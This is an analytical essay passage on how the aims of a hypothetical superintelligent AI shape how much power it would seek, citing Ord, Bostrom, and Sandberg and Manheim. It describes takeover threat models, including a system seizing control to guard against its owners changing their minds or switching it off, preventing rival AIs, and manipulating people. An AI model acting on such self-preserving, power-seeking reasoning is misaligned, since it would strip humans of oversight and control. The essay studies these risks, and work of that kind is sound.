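A system with a modest aim may not need to seize power. If it wanted only to keep its data centre running, it could earn the rent by doing useful work, and its owners might be glad to let it. But it would need much more power if it insisted on near certainty. Useful work might give the data centre a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years. To raise that to 99.999 percent, the system would have to reduce the risk of wars, power cuts and its owners changing their minds, which it could do only by controlling far more than one building.

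To prevent rival AIs, the system has to win control and then keep it everywhere without a break, because one hidden laboratory could be enough to defeat the aim. Drift among copies would do the most damage to this kind of aim. However, the aim doesn't require control of other galaxies, so the light-speed delay would hardly matter until someone left the solar system.

Aims that grow with resources can never be fully achieved, so success is a matter of degree. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the reachable universe is finite under every theory cosmologists currently debate. Ord allows for a case in which it is infinite, but suspects that most of the distant matter would decay before anyone reached it. The aim of living for ever faces another limit because, as Bostrom points out, a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself.

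A system with an aim of this kind could be very patient. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, but that is only one part in five billion of the total, and even a billion-year delay would lose only about 20 percent. Waiting a century would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one in 50 million. The risk that people would switch the system off or build a rival during that century is far greater than that, so it would rush to make itself safe but not to launch anything.

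Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so Ord suggests that a system that wanted to compute as much as possible might also benefit from waiting more than a trillion years before starting. He notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy, and that hardware may never work at such low temperatures.

Power is much less useful for aims that depend on other people's free choices. A superintelligence that wanted to win a fair election couldn't do so by rigging the vote or threatening voters. It could improve its chances only by being worth voting for, and the voters could still reject it. How much this protects people depends on exactly what the system wants. If it merely wanted everyone to say they approved of it, it could frighten them or alter their brains, and for that it would again need control of the Earth.

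No amount of power can achieve an aim that physics or logic forbids, though sometimes only part of an aim is impossible. A superintelligence that wanted to rule 20 billion galaxies from a single location couldn't do so, because replies from most of them could never reach it. It might still fill them with copies of itself that ruled on its behalf. Whether that gave it what it wanted would depend on whether it cared about giving the orders itself or only about their results.
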